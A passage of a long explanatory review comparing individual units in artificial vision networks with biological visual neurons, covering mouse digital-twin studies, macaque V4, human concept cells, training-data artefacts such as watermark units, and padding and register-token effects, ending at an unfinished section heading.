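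The team also asked whether the border between the two subfields lines up with the edges of objects. They used bird photographs in which people had marked the outline of each bird, and selected the 100 crops with the highest predicted response for each neuron. In 51.4% of neurons, the border between bird and background matched the border between the subfields better in these crops than in random ones, and in 4.9% it matched worse.

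In a more controlled version, they replaced the bird and background with striped patterns, called gratings, that differed in spatial frequency, orientation, both or neither. For 99.1% of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary. Three of the four sets of images had boundaries, which makes that figure less striking. But most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single uniform grating, so the result still distinguishes the mouse neurons from these textbook types. The best boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, orientation alone for 21.6% and both for 38.3%.

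A single cycle of the high-frequency gratings spanned roughly 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, so even these "fine" gratings would look very coarse to a person.

| Finding | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty dissimilar images all drive the neuron | Recorded in mice | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Texture in one subfield, fixed pattern in the other | Recorded in mice | 86% of the response to the twenty images |
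| Texture across the whole receptive field | Recorded in mice | 31% of the response to the twenty images |
| Finer detail in the variable subfield | Predicted by the twins | 76.5% of neurons |
| Best grating image contains a boundary | Predicted by the twins | 99.1% of neurons |

Experiments in mice confirmed the two-part structure, but the evidence that the two subfields prefer different spatial frequencies, the property that gives high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks their name, comes from the twins' predictions. The published tests in mice did not vary the frequency of each subfield separately. The University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026) does not make this distinction. It calls the subfields' different spatial frequencies the key factor and quotes Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, as saying that the best images "are not fantasies of our AI model"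 because experiments in mice confirmed the predicted properties.

### Could the digital twin have created the pattern?

Like InceptionV1, the digital twin is a convolutional network, and its training images came from the same collection. If such networks tend to represent images as textures and boundaries, images generated with them might show those features regardless of what the neurons respond to. A resemblance between mouse neurons and artificial units would then partly be a resemblance between the digital twin and InceptionV1.

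The best evidence that the method does not make every cell look bipartite comes from a simulation. Ding and colleagues generated noisy responses from 60 artificial simple cells and 60 artificial complex cells, trained networks of the same design on them, and ran the same image optimisation. The results looked like simple and complex cells. However, the simulation tested only these two kinds of cell, both much simpler than a real neuron.

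The team also changed the starting images, the measure of difference between images, the optimisation method and the network's architecture. Each neuron's new images still resembled its original ones. This makes it unlikely that one particular network caused the pattern, but all the networks learned from the same recordings, so a fault in the recordings would affect them all.

The microscope may have mixed light from neighbouring neurons, which could make two neurons with different preferences look like a single neuron with two subfields. The team checked this with electrical recordings from six other mice and found similar values for the invariance measures, with no sign that contaminated recordings had higher ones. Eye movement could also blur a neuron's preferred pattern and make the neuron seem tolerant of shifts, but twins trained only on trials with little eye movement gave the same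 result.

The responses of the mice are independent of all this. If the twin were badly mistaken, the images it designed would have failed in the animal, but most succeeded. A success shows that an image drives the neuron well, but it doesn't rule out another, equally effective stimulus that the twin never represented. The worry is stronger for the frequency bias, which has not been tested this way, though the near-absence of a bias in the simulated cells counts in its favour.

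### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues write that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and suggest that biological and artificial vision may both use it to find boundaries. They based this on a comparison of two descriptions and did not compare any individual unit with any individual neuron.

The units and most of the mouse neurons have broadly similar selectivity, since both respond strongly to finer detail on one side and coarser detail on the other. However, the two sides seem to contribute unequally in the mouse. The mouse neurons kept 74% of their response without the fixed subfield and 33% without the variable one, whereas the toy detector described earlier keeps half its response when either side is blank. The toy detector's numbers were only for illustration, and nobody has published the same measurement for the real units in InceptionV1. Still, a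 neuron that keeps about three-quarters of its response when there is texture on one side and nothing on the other is not a very strict detector of a change in frequency.

Invariance is harder to judge. The mouse neurons tolerate shifts of the fine texture but require a particular coarse pattern in a particular place. In InceptionV1, the lower units that supply the detectors' coarse side respond to coarse patterns at many rotations, which suggests that the detectors, unlike the mouse neurons, might tolerate changes on both sides. The question is open because the published tests did not shift the pattern on one side while holding the other still.

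InceptionV1 and mouse V1 also differ in how common the property is. InceptionV1 has a family of fifteen high-low frequency detectors, whereas about three-quarters of a random sample of 1,200 well-predicted mouse neurons showed the frequency bias. Mouse V1 may contain many high-low frequency detectors, but it seems at least as likely that a weak frequency bias is a general feature of mouse V1 and that only some of the neurons with the bias would count as counterparts of the units.

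Unlike Schubert and colleagues, who traced the inputs behind the units' responses, Ding and colleagues did not trace those behind the two subfields. They hope more complete wiring data will show how a neuron's inputs together produce the subfields.

A direct comparison would not be difficult in principle. Researchers could show the mice the rotating fine-and-coarse stimuli that produced the units' tuning curves, or present the neurons' twenty images to InceptionV1 and see which units respond. The 2026 study reports neither test. It also includes no primates, which Ding and colleagues name as an important next comparison. The high-low frequency detector therefore has a partial counterpart in one species, found in a study that was not designed to look for it.

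### Texture-defined edges in cat cortex

The response type may have been less unfamiliar than it seemed in 2021. Physiologists had long known that some neurons respond to edges between areas of equal average brightness. They call these second-order edges, and they call edges between light and dark first-order edges.

In the 1990s, Curtis Baker's laboratory studied such neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Zhou and Baker used fine gratings whose contrast rose and fell in broad bands. Some neurons responded to the bands, even though the stripes were too fine to drive them alone. Mareschal and Baker then varied the stripes and the bands independently and found the neurons selective for the orientation of both. A common explanation is that many small filters first detect the fine pattern and a larger filter then compares their outputs across space. The high-low detectors in InceptionV1 similarly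 compare the outputs of texture units on the two sides of their receptive fields.

The cat neurons in Mareschal and Baker's experiments are not exact counterparts of high-low frequency detectors either. The stimuli had the same fine pattern throughout and varied only its contrast, so each boundary separated high-contrast texture from low-contrast texture. A neuron could respond to such a boundary using only fine-texture inputs, whereas a high-low frequency detector also prefers coarse detail on the other side. The neurons also responded to ordinary light-dark edges.

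Ding and colleagues place their neurons in this tradition, describing spatial frequency as a second-order cue and citing a 2006 study by Zhan and Baker on how cortical orientation maps respond to different kinds of boundary. In 2021, only the specific combination of fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other lacked a known counterpart. The broader family of neurons that respond to a change in texture had been in the literature for more than twenty years, so a physiologist who worked on second-order edges might have found the units less surprising than their discoverers did.

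### Feature groups in macaque V4

The macaque studies look at a later stage of vision and compare neurons with a wider range of units. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, recorded more than 1,200 neurons in two monkeys and used digital twins to design the image that would most strongly excite each one. The images fell into groups, including patches of oriented fur, grids, curves and shapes that look like eyes. The team writes that these groups closely resemble the features of units in the early and middle layers of image-classification networks.

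If this is right, quite a few units that seem unique to artificial networks resemble neurons in monkeys. But the risk of circularity is greater here than in the mouse study. Ding and colleagues trained their twins' shared layers on mouse recordings, whereas Willeke and colleagues took theirs from ResNet-50, a network that had already learned to classify photographs, and fitted only the last step to the neurons. Their model therefore had to represent every V4 neuron as a combination of ResNet-50's existing features, which made some resemblance to such features likely from the start. In their assessment, published with the paper in the journal *eLife*, the editors also ask for additional controls on how far the results depend on modelling choices.

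The team tested best images in the animal, for 55 neurons in one monkey. The images drove their neurons more strongly than the seven best matches from 5,000 photographs. This shows that the twins had captured something real about each neuron, but not that a twin built on different features would also have produced images of fur and grids.

One way to reduce this dependence is to use the neuron's responses to guide the search. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, showed monkeys synthetic images and used each neuron's firing rate as a score. An algorithm kept the image codes that scored well and varied them to produce the next batch, without a fitted model of the neuron. They ran each search in parallel with two image generators, one that makes texture-like pictures and one that makes realistic objects.

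In V1, the texture generator led to a reliable increase in firing in all ten searches, and the object generator in none. In V4, the texture generator did so in 37 of 38 searches and the object generator in 20. In posterior IT, an early part of IT, the counts were nearly equal, at 67 and 65 of 106. Wang and Ponce ran the same searches on units in convolutional networks, and the texture generator produced stronger responses in every layer they tested, even the last, where each unit stands for a kind of object. The later stages of the networks and the brain seem to differ in this respect, though the generators are also networks, and the searches can only find images that a generator can make.

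Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to describe in words what macaque neurons respond to. A language model read captions of the photographs predicted to most excite or suppress a neuron and wrote a short description of what the photographs had in common. An image generator made new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of 205 V4 neurons, the pictures meant to excite the neuron reached the top 5% of its predicted responses to photographs. Random photographs did so for about 10% of neurons.

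Verbal descriptions would make it easier to search for counterparts on a large scale, because researchers already have similar tools for describing artificial units. So far the descriptions have been tested only on twins, so they carry over any errors in the twins. They may also be too imprecise to identify counterparts. "Fine texture beside coarse texture" fits both the units in InceptionV1 and the neurons in mouse V1, but omits the differences between them.

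### Images that suppress a neuron

A neuron's best image shows only the top of its response range. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied the images that evoke the weakest responses and found that V4 neurons have a property many network units lack.

They started from the distribution of a neuron's responses to many photographs. The distribution has one long tail if most photographs produce almost no response and a few produce a strong one, and two if some photographs push the response well above its usual level and others push it well below. They measured the asymmetry with skewness, the average of ((r − mean) / standard deviation)³ over all responses *r*, which is near zero for a symmetrical distribution and large for one with a single long tail on the right. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50. It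 was 0.69 for neurons in IT and 4.43 for units in a late layer of the network.

Part of this difference follows from rectification, which cuts off the lower tail of a unit's responses. The toy high-low detector, for example, gives the same zero response to uniform texture and to the reverse of its preferred pattern. A V4 neuron has a baseline firing rate, and its response can drop below that baseline.

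To find out whether particular images do this, the team used digital twins to search 500,000 photographs for the ten that should excite each neuron most (its preferred images) and the ten that should suppress it most (its anti-preferred images). When monkeys were shown these images, a typical neuron responded more strongly to its preferred images than to 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs. Its response to its anti-preferred images was stronger than its response to only 5.5% of the random photographs. The anti-preferred images also reduced firing below the level for a blank grey screen, so they did more than fail to excite the neuron.

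V4 neurons do not seem to work by a simple subtraction like the toy detector's, which would make the anti-preferred image the reverse of the preferred one. Among the twins, two neurons with similar preferred images were hardly more likely than chance to have similar anti-preferred images. Removing the rectification from ResNet-50 doesn't reproduce the property either. When the team predicted V4 responses from a weighted sum of the network's units, using only the units' negative values gave the worst predictions. So the units do take negative values before rectification, but the features that produce them do not match those that suppress V4 neurons.

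Gondur and colleagues also tested whether people can make sense of anti-preferred images. Volunteers saw two photographs, guessed which would produce the larger response, and then learned the answer. Before a block of 100 pairs, they saw preferred images, anti-preferred images, a mixture of both, or no images. For V4, they did best with the mixture, and about as well with preferred images alone as with no images. For ResNet-50 units, they did as well with preferred images alone as with the mixture, and worse with anti-preferred images alone.

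The V4 half of this experiment used ten twins in place of recorded neurons, because the real responses were too noisy for people to predict. Both halves therefore tested artificial networks, and people found anti-preferred images useful for understanding the kind trained on V4 recordings but not the kind trained to label photographs. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only ten examples of each and the volunteers were scientists. Gondur and colleagues also acknowledge that the electrodes may sometimes have picked up several neurons together. But the suppression did appear in the monkeys' own responses, so a search for counterparts based only on best images could pair a unit with a neuron that behaves quite differently at the other end of its response range.

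## Units shaped by training images and labels

The mice and monkeys in these recordings had learned to see by looking at their surroundings, while InceptionV1 learned only from photographs that people chose to take and keep, each with one of 1,000 labels. Some of its units respond to things that are common in such a collection and seem rare elsewhere, so the collection is the likely explanation for them. But a unit that looks like a product of the data may respond to something that animals also see every day.

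### Greyscale images, fur and dog heads

*Zoom In* sorts all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. It examines a few families in detail, but many units received only a few minutes of study, so some labels are more reliable than others. It describes the appearance of similar families in other networks, even beyond the first layer, as more surprising than any single family.

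One family in mixed3a responds where colour is absent. Earlier layers contain units that contrast a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow, whereas these black-and-white units contrast colour with no colour at all. Almost all of their large weights are negative, so that any colour reduces the response. Roughly, a unit computes

r = max(0, b − w_1·c_1 − w_2·c_2 − …)

where the *c*'s are the responses of colour units in the layer below, the *w*'s are the sizes of the weights and *b* is a positive constant. If *b* and all the weights were 1, a grey patch would give a response of 1, a patch that drove a single colour unit at 0.6 would give 0.4, and a strongly coloured patch would give 0.

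The researchers suggested that these units help the network to recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common under some ImageNet labels than others. A later unit responds to black-and-white portraits. But a unit in mixed3a receives input from only a small part of the image, where a grey wall looks the same in colour and greyscale photographs. Stone, metal and cloudy skies are grey too, so the units might well appear in a network that had never processed a greyscale photograph.

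The researchers did not report looking for a biological counterpart, so "no known counterpart" applies here only in its weakest sense. A counterpart would be a neuron suppressed by colour, not one that ignores it. Researchers could distinguish the two using the anti-preferred images that Gondur and colleagues used in V4.

In the next layer, mixed3b, the researchers found oriented fur detectors. These combine simpler fur units so that the hairs converge, as they do where hair parts on a head. The researchers thought this circuit was probably specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs. But the images that Willeke and colleagues designed for macaque V4 neurons also included patches of oriented fur. This is weak evidence of a counterpart because their method risks circularity, though a neuron that responded to fur would not be surprising, since macaques see a lot of it.

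The best-known units of this kind respond to dog heads. More than a hundred of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, and telling a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute requires analyzing the head in detail. One of the three examples in *Zoom In* is a unit that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues traced its inputs to separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other before the unit combines them.

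The breed labels are a plausible cause of these units, but a dog unit can form without them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report one in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet. Dogs are popular on the internet too, so the training images could still be a cause. The labels may explain how finely InceptionV1 analyses dogs rather than why it has dog units at all.

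The work on InceptionV1 does not include a search for biological neurons that prefer dog heads. A dog's head is a kind of face, and primate IT has neurons that respond to faces, so the network's dog-head unit may be a specialised version of a face-responsive neuron.

### Watermarks and overlaid text

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found units that respond to watermarks in three networks trained on ImageNet, although ImageNet has no label for watermarks and they are unrelated to the objects photographed. The researchers wanted a way to find units that had learned something irrelevant to the task without using the training images or guessing in advance what those units had learned.

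Their method generates feature visualizations for every unit in a layer and shows them to the whole layer. For unit *i*, this produces a list *r_i* of the average response of each unit in the layer to unit *i*'s images. The distance between two units is

d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the two units' images produce the same pattern of responses, and about 0.71 when the patterns have nothing in common. A standard algorithm then picks out the units most isolated from their neighbours.

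Unit 154, one of the isolated units among the 512 in a late layer of ResNet18, had visualizations that looked like Chinese characters. To test whether it responded to such characters, the team took ordinary photographs and made copies with a watermark of random Chinese characters. When a watermarked and a clean photograph are picked at random, unit 154 responds more strongly to the watermarked one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit unaffected by watermarks. Because the characters were random, the unit cannot have been responding to a particular word or phrase. Its nearest neighbours by the distance measure were also sensitive to the watermarks.

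The team found four similar units in MobileNetV2 and one in DenseNet121. DenseNet121 also has a unit for Latin letters, which the method flagged only after the team widened the search from the most isolated 1% of units to the most isolated 3.5%.

A watermark unit can reduce errors in training if watermarks are more common under some labels than others. Bykov and colleagues gave ResNet18 the visualizations of unit 154 and its neighbours, and the network mostly labelled them "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Other researchers had already reported that Chinese watermarks are associated with the "carton" label in ImageNet. This is a fairly specific explanation of how the photographs and labels could have produced the unit. No explanation as specific exists for the black-and-white units.

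The test is less informative about what else activates the unit. It compares photographs with and without characters, so a unit that responded to any dense pattern of thin strokes might also score well on it.

*DORA* does not compare its units with brains, so here too no one has looked for a counterpart. The right place to look would be in people who can read. Anyone who reads Chinese must have neurons that respond differently to characters than to other marks, though presumably those neurons respond to writing in general and not specifically to watermarks.

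### Camera traces in a whole layer

Photographs also carry traces that people rarely notice, such as those from file compression or the camera's sensor. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 trained networks retain this information. For each network, they trained a classifier to predict how an image had been processed, or which camera had taken it, using only weighted sums of the numbers with which the network summarises the image.

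The networks encoded information about how a photograph was compressed and which make of camera took it, especially if they were trained on images with captions. With the best of these caption-trained networks, the classifier picked the correct compression setting out of six more than 80% of the time. For the camera test, the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could not identify a make from what its owners tend to photograph, such as birds. Guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained network, and more than 30% with some.

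These traces can interfere with recognition. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture of each pair to search for the other. One network that was nearly perfect at this fell below 85% when the non-matching pictures came from the same type of camera as the search picture.

None of this shows that any network has a camera unit, because a classifier can combine very weak evidence from many units. Suppose a network summarises an image as 768 numbers, and photographs from two cameras differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each. If the numbers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best possible accuracy with *n* of them is

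accuracy = Φ(0.1 · √n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single number gives 52%, barely better than guessing, and all 768 together give 92%. A physiologist who recorded from these units one at a time would find nothing that looked like a response to cameras.

CLIP is a real example of the same gap. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of Goh and colleagues' work, reports that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco unit but found none, and concluded that the information must be spread over the network's activity in some other way.

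Ramos and colleagues did not identify an individual unit tied to camera traces, so there is not yet one to compare with a neuron. The fair comparison would be with a population of neurons, but an animal that has never looked at a screen or a print would have had no compressed images to learn from.

### Multimodal units in CLIP

CLIP has two halves, one for images and one for captions, and is trained to give each image a summary close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Goh and colleagues studied the image half, mainly in a mid-sized version of the network. They found units in its last convolutional layer that respond to a subject however an image presents it. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". In InceptionV1, by contrast, a unit for people responds to photographs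 of faces but not appreciably to drawings of faces or to text.

The researchers call such units multimodal. They checked 50 units from the layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, give or take about 12 percentage points. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The layer also has units for watermarks, for the ending "-ing" and for signs of digital alteration, so some of CLIP's units are as tied to the internet as any in ResNet18.

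The team checked a unit for Donald Trump in the most detail. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Among the images that produced responses above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker responses.

Photographs may not show what such a unit detects if the collection lacks the right ones. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a CLIP unit for *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no suitable pictures of the films, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most strongly do not reveal what it detects, but the feature visualization does.

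The training data seem to strongly influence which units form. Trump was the only person with a unit in every version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues examined. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the team thinks data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well. But frequency in the data can't fully explain which units form, because every version has a unit for Australia and some have none for the United Kingdom. The team guesses that the United Kingdom is easily absorbed into a unit for Europe.

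### Concept cells in people

Goh and colleagues introduced these units by comparing them with human neurons. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that respond to a particular person or thing. They recorded these concept cells in patients with severe epilepsy who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the most famous one responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks.

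Some concept cells also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 study of a neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston neuron similarly responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The weaker responses of CLIP's Trump unit to Mike Pence look like much the same kind of association.

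Even among these neurons, not all respond to a name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 17 patients, in which 314 neurons or small clusters of neurons each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name.

The Spider-Man unit and a concept cell are therefore about as similar in selectivity, and in tolerance of different pictures and written names, as any unit and neuron discussed so far. The circuits around them differ more. Concept cells lie beyond the visual pathway that ends in IT and can respond without a picture, whereas a unit in CLIP's image half responds only to an image. When patients in a study by Niediek and colleagues recalled a story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds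 before the matching picture appeared.

CLIP's units also seem to depend more on spelling. One of them responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script, such as Arabic or Chinese, that activated units for its meaning, although these scripts do activate units for the regions where they are used.

The most striking difference is how the whole network uses text. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI describes a related case, a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Writing those characters over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

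These mistakes are evidence that CLIP's units and concept cells play different roles in their circuits, but they tell us little about selectivity or invariance. A person who reads "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat may well have an iPod concept cell that responds to the word. The person still wouldn't take the meerkat for an iPod, because people also have some way of telling a label from the thing it is attached to. In addition, CLIP was trained to match images with captions rather than to name objects, and on the internet the writing in an image is often a good clue to its caption.

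Goh and colleagues proposed a counterpart for these units in the medial temporal lobe, so it would be wrong to say that none is known. Whether there is one in the visual pathway itself is still an open question. Their comparison rests on published descriptions, as does the one between high-low frequency detectors and mouse neurons. No one in these studies showed the same set of images to both CLIP and a patient.

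Concept cells also weaken the idea that dependence on training data separates units from neurons, because these cells depend on what a person has learned. A patient who had never heard of Jennifer Aniston could not have had a neuron for her. One neuron in the 2026 study responded to the picture and the written name of a "Professor Elger", and a C. E. Elger of the epilepsy department in Bonn co-wrote the study.

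### Retraining without the suspected images

The evidence that the training data produce these units is so far indirect. The direct test would be to retrain the network without the suspected images, such as ImageNet's watermarked photographs or dog breeds, and see whether the unit disappears. Other photographs would replace them to keep the total the same. Because the units that form vary between training runs, both versions would need several runs from different random starting weights. Researchers would also have to search every unit in the new networks for the response, since a watermark detector that was unit 154 in one network could have any number in the next.

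None of the studies described here did this for any of the units in question, though some came close. Bykov and colleagues took the trained DenseNet121 and continued training it on chest X-rays, allowing all the weights to change. The score of the unit for Latin letters fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. This shows that such a unit can persist after training on the original photographs ends, but because the network already had the unit at the start, the experiment can't show what produced it. X-rays can also carry printed markers, which might have helped preserve the unit.

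Ramos and colleagues trained two versions of a CLIP-style network from scratch on the same 15 million images. For one version, they randomly changed the colours, removed colour or blurred the images during training. With that version, the classifier had much more trouble telling how a photograph had been processed. The effect on identifying camera settings was smaller and less consistent. This is good evidence that the treatment of training images affects what a layer retains. Other factors must also matter, because SigLIP, another caption-trained network, retains less information about compression without any such treatment. The experiment did not test the effect of removing images from the training set. It also measured the layer as a whole, so it does not show what happens to single units.

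The same approach could be applied to units with little extra work. When a network is often trained on the same photograph with and without colour, under the same label, distinguishing the two versions is less useful. The black-and-white units in mixed3a should therefore weaken or disappear under this training if they exist to detect greyscale photographs, but largely survive if they exist because stone and metal are grey.

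## Units that arise from image padding and transformer tokens

Retraining a network to find out why it has a particular unit takes a lot of compute. Researchers can test some units more quickly because these units depend on a part of the network that can be changed after training. One group detects the border of zeros around an image in a convolutional network. Another produces abnormally large tokens in vision transformers.

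### How zeros at the border reveal position

A filter should respond to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. But its response differs near the edge of the image, because most convolutional networks add a border of zeros (zero padding) at every layer.

Take a one-dimensional filter [1, 1, 1] and a constant row of ones. Inside the row, the filter covers three ones and gives 3. At either end it covers two ones and a padded zero, and gives 2. The row is the same everywhere, but the output is different at the edge. If further layers apply the same filter, the difference spreads inwards:

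| | Edge | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 |

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks retain information about position. They froze the weights of two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They then trained a small added module to turn the networks' activity into the same smooth left-to-right gradient for every photograph. The gradient is unrelated to the photographs' content, so the module can only succeed if the activity contains information about position.

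The rank correlation between the module's output and the true ramp was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, but only 0.01 when the module worked directly from the pixels. The correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.99 even on plain black or white images, so the position information did not come from familiar layouts such as sky above ground.

Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced its score from 0.74 to 0.38. The drop may overstate the role of padding, because the network was trained with it and removing it could disrupt the network in other ways. But padding also made a difference in the reverse test, where adding a one-pixel border of zeros to the bare module raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that networks without padding do not encode position at all, which is hard to reconcile with the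 0.38 that VGG16 still scored without it.

### Blind spots in a traffic-light detector

Padding can also interfere with what a network detects. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) begins with a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift of the scene.

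The team gave the network an image of zeros, so that any pattern in its layers had to come from the network. The first layer's output was constant. The second had a deviation one pixel wide along the border, which thickened in later layers and became lines running across the feature maps. At some positions these lines made the detector favour "background". A traffic light there received a score of only 7%, but shifting the scene up or down made the light detectable again. Padding with mirrored image values instead of zeros removed the blind spot.

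The size of the training images can also make filters lopsided. Networks such as ResNet shrink their maps by moving the filter two positions at a time. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the filter reaches the padding zeros on the top and left but never those on the bottom and right, so some layers learn asymmetric filters. When the team retrained with 225 by 225 pixels, which makes the padding even, the filters became much more symmetrical and the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 75.7% to 76.0%. The extra pixels contained no new information, so some of the asymmetry comes from the arbitrary choice of image size.

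### Units that detect the border

The position test and the line patterns concern whole layers. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for individual units that respond distinctively to padding. For each unit, they compared the responses along one border with those in the rest of the image, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

KS = max over *r* of |F_border(r) − F_centre(r)|

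Here *F(r)* is the fraction of responses that are no larger than *r*. The statistic is 0 if the two sets of responses have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

An ordinary edge detector can also score highly, because a row of zeros beside an image looks like an edge. The team therefore made a second comparison, between the border responses and an equal number of the most extreme responses from the centre. A unit had to exceed 0.5 in both comparisons. This left 81 units in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). These make up about 2% to 3% of the units tested. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 raises the count in ResNet-50 to 193.

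The team then replaced the zeros with reflected image values. In the examples shown, the units stopped distinguishing the border from the centre, which is direct evidence that they had been responding to the padding.

To test whether the network uses these units, the team changed the padding for only the 81 units in ResNet-50, and then, as a control, for 81 others chosen at random from the same layers. Changing the border units altered the output by more than a set threshold for about 5,000 of the 50,000 test images, compared with about 13 for the random units. The average probability of "cheetah" rose by 10% of its original value, and that of "drum" fell by 9%. Only 67 of the 5,000 most affected images received a different label, so the border units seem to adjust the network's confidence but rarely change its answer. The comparison would be stronger with several random sets, since a single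 set can be unusual.

### Abnormally large tokens

Vision transformers can produce a few tokens with unusually large norms. A token's norm, or size, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported that most tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers first stood out around layer 15 of 40. They usually represented patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as parts of a plain background.

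The outliers also held less information about their patch's position and more about the whole image. A simple classifier could name a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from a single ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy at identifying what the whole image showed was 79.1% from an outlier and 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the network discards redundant patches and reuses their tokens as working memory for the whole image.

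They tested this by training networks with a few extra tokens that represented no part of the image. They called the tokens registers, after the small memory slots in a computer's processor. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the image patches.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the main results for the same version of DINOv2 but shows that some do not hold in other networks. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in large DINOv2 networks, but the reproduction found them in several small networks of other kinds. In PVT-b2, a transformer that shrinks its token grid in stages, the large tokens revealed their position perfectly and were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying the image, the opposite of the original pattern.

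Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that DINOv2-L, the next size down in the public series, could give a patch excessive attention without its token having an unusually large norm. Part of this disagreement may come from their measuring the last layer's output, since other work on DINOv2-L shows that the largest norms drop in that layer.

### Finding the register neurons

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers to a few units in the small network that follows attention in each layer. These units are comparable to channels, since the same weights apply to every token.

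The team first measured the largest token after every attention step and every small network, averaged over 1,000 photographs. In OpenCLIP, an openly available network of the CLIP kind, it jumped after the small network in layer 6. Fewer than ten units there had consistently high responses at the outlier, so the team searched the preceding layers for similar units. They scored each unit *u* by its average response at outlier positions:

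s_u = (1/M) Σ_I (1/|O_I|) Σ a_u(I, p), with the inner sum over every *p* in *O_I*

*M* is the number of images, *O_I* is the set of outlier positions in image *I*, and *a_u(I, p)* is the unit's response at position *p*. The team selected the ten highest-scoring units in OpenCLIP as its "register neurons" and 45 in DINOv2-L.

The score does not subtract a unit's response at ordinary patches, so a unit that was highly active everywhere would also rank near the top. The evidence that these units create outliers comes from an intervention. For each register neuron, the team took its highest response anywhere in the image, copied it to a token of their choice, and set the unit's response to zero everywhere else. For example, if a unit's responses at four patches were 0.1, 9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the team chose the fourth patch, the responses would become 0, 0, 0 and 9.

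The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and so did the attention it attracted. The team could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen units had little effect, even when the team gave them the register neurons' high values, so high activity alone is not enough. Unlike the random units, the register neurons also have unusually large output weights to a few particular entries of the token.

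This is better causal evidence than exists for most units described so far, and feature visualization could easily have missed the units' function. Outliers tend to fall on plain background, so the photographs and patches that activate a register neuron might suggest that it detects empty sky, although its function in the network has little to do with sky. Jiang and colleagues describe the units' role as independent of the image, which goes slightly too far, because the image influences where the outliers appear.

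### Moving the activity out of the image

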